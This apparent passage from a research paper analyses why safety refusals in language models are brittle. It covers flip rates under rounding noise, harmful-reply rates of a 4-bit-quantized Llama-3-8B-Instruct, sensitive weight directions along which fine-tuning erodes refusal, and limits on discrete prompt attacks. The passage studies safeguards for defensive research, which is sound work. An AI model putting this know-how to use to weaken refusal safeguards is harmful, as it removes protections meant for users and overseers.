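Whether a refusal flips depends on the gap $m$ as well as on the noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a simple formula for such flips in reward models, which score the replies of other models. If rounding adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the gap, the decision flips with probability $\Phi(-|m|/\tau)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips occurred where the gap was smaller than 2τ. The formula was less accurate for some models that act as judges.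 For one judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. At best, mean-field theory could predict τ but not the gaps, which result from training.

Safety training is also feature learning, and it can change brittleness. Rounding the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits raised its share of harmful replies from 10.7% to 21.0%. After Liu and colleagues gave the model another 100 steps of safety training, the same rounding raised the share from 6.7% to 9.0%. The architecture and the initial variances were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

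The most serious objection concerns directions. Two theories of how fine-tuning weakens refusal, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attribute the loss to a few directions in weight space along which safety behavior changes sharply. To second order, a weight change δ alters this behavior by

$$\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions and $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity along each. A random δ averages over all the $\lambda_i$, while a targeted one can follow the largest. Suppose that one million of a model's 7 billion directions were equally sensitive and the rest not at all. A random change would then have 1/7,000 of the effect of an equally long change along a sensitive direction.

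*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* adds that even harmless fine-tuning can end up moving the weights in the sensitive directions. The first steps may be almost perpendicular to those directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. *AsFT* (2025) also finds that a model tolerates weight changes much better in some directions than in others. These theories make a distinction similar to the one between average and worst-case stretching in mean-field theory, but the sensitive directions come from the trained model, and the initial variances do not determine them.

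Attacks through the prompt raise a further difficulty because text is discrete. A prompt of 200 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has about 820,000 input entries, so the random-network estimate $1/\sqrt n$ gives a relative boundary distance of 0.11%. Replacing one token with an unrelated one of equal length changes the whole input by about $\sqrt{2/200}$, or 10%. The smallest available change is therefore about 90 times as long as the estimated distance, but it can point in only a limited number of directions. We cannot tell from the estimate whether any of these replacements turns a refusal into compliance. This difficulty does not apply to noise or rounding inside the network, where small continuous changes are possible.

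A direct test would train models of the same shape from different initial variances, give them identical safety training, and compare how quickly noise degrades refusal and general ability. If the initial χ mattered specifically for refusal, the difference between the two rates would vary with χ. The theory gives little reason to expect this in transformers, because normalized residual networks start close to the edge of chaos for almost any choice of variances.
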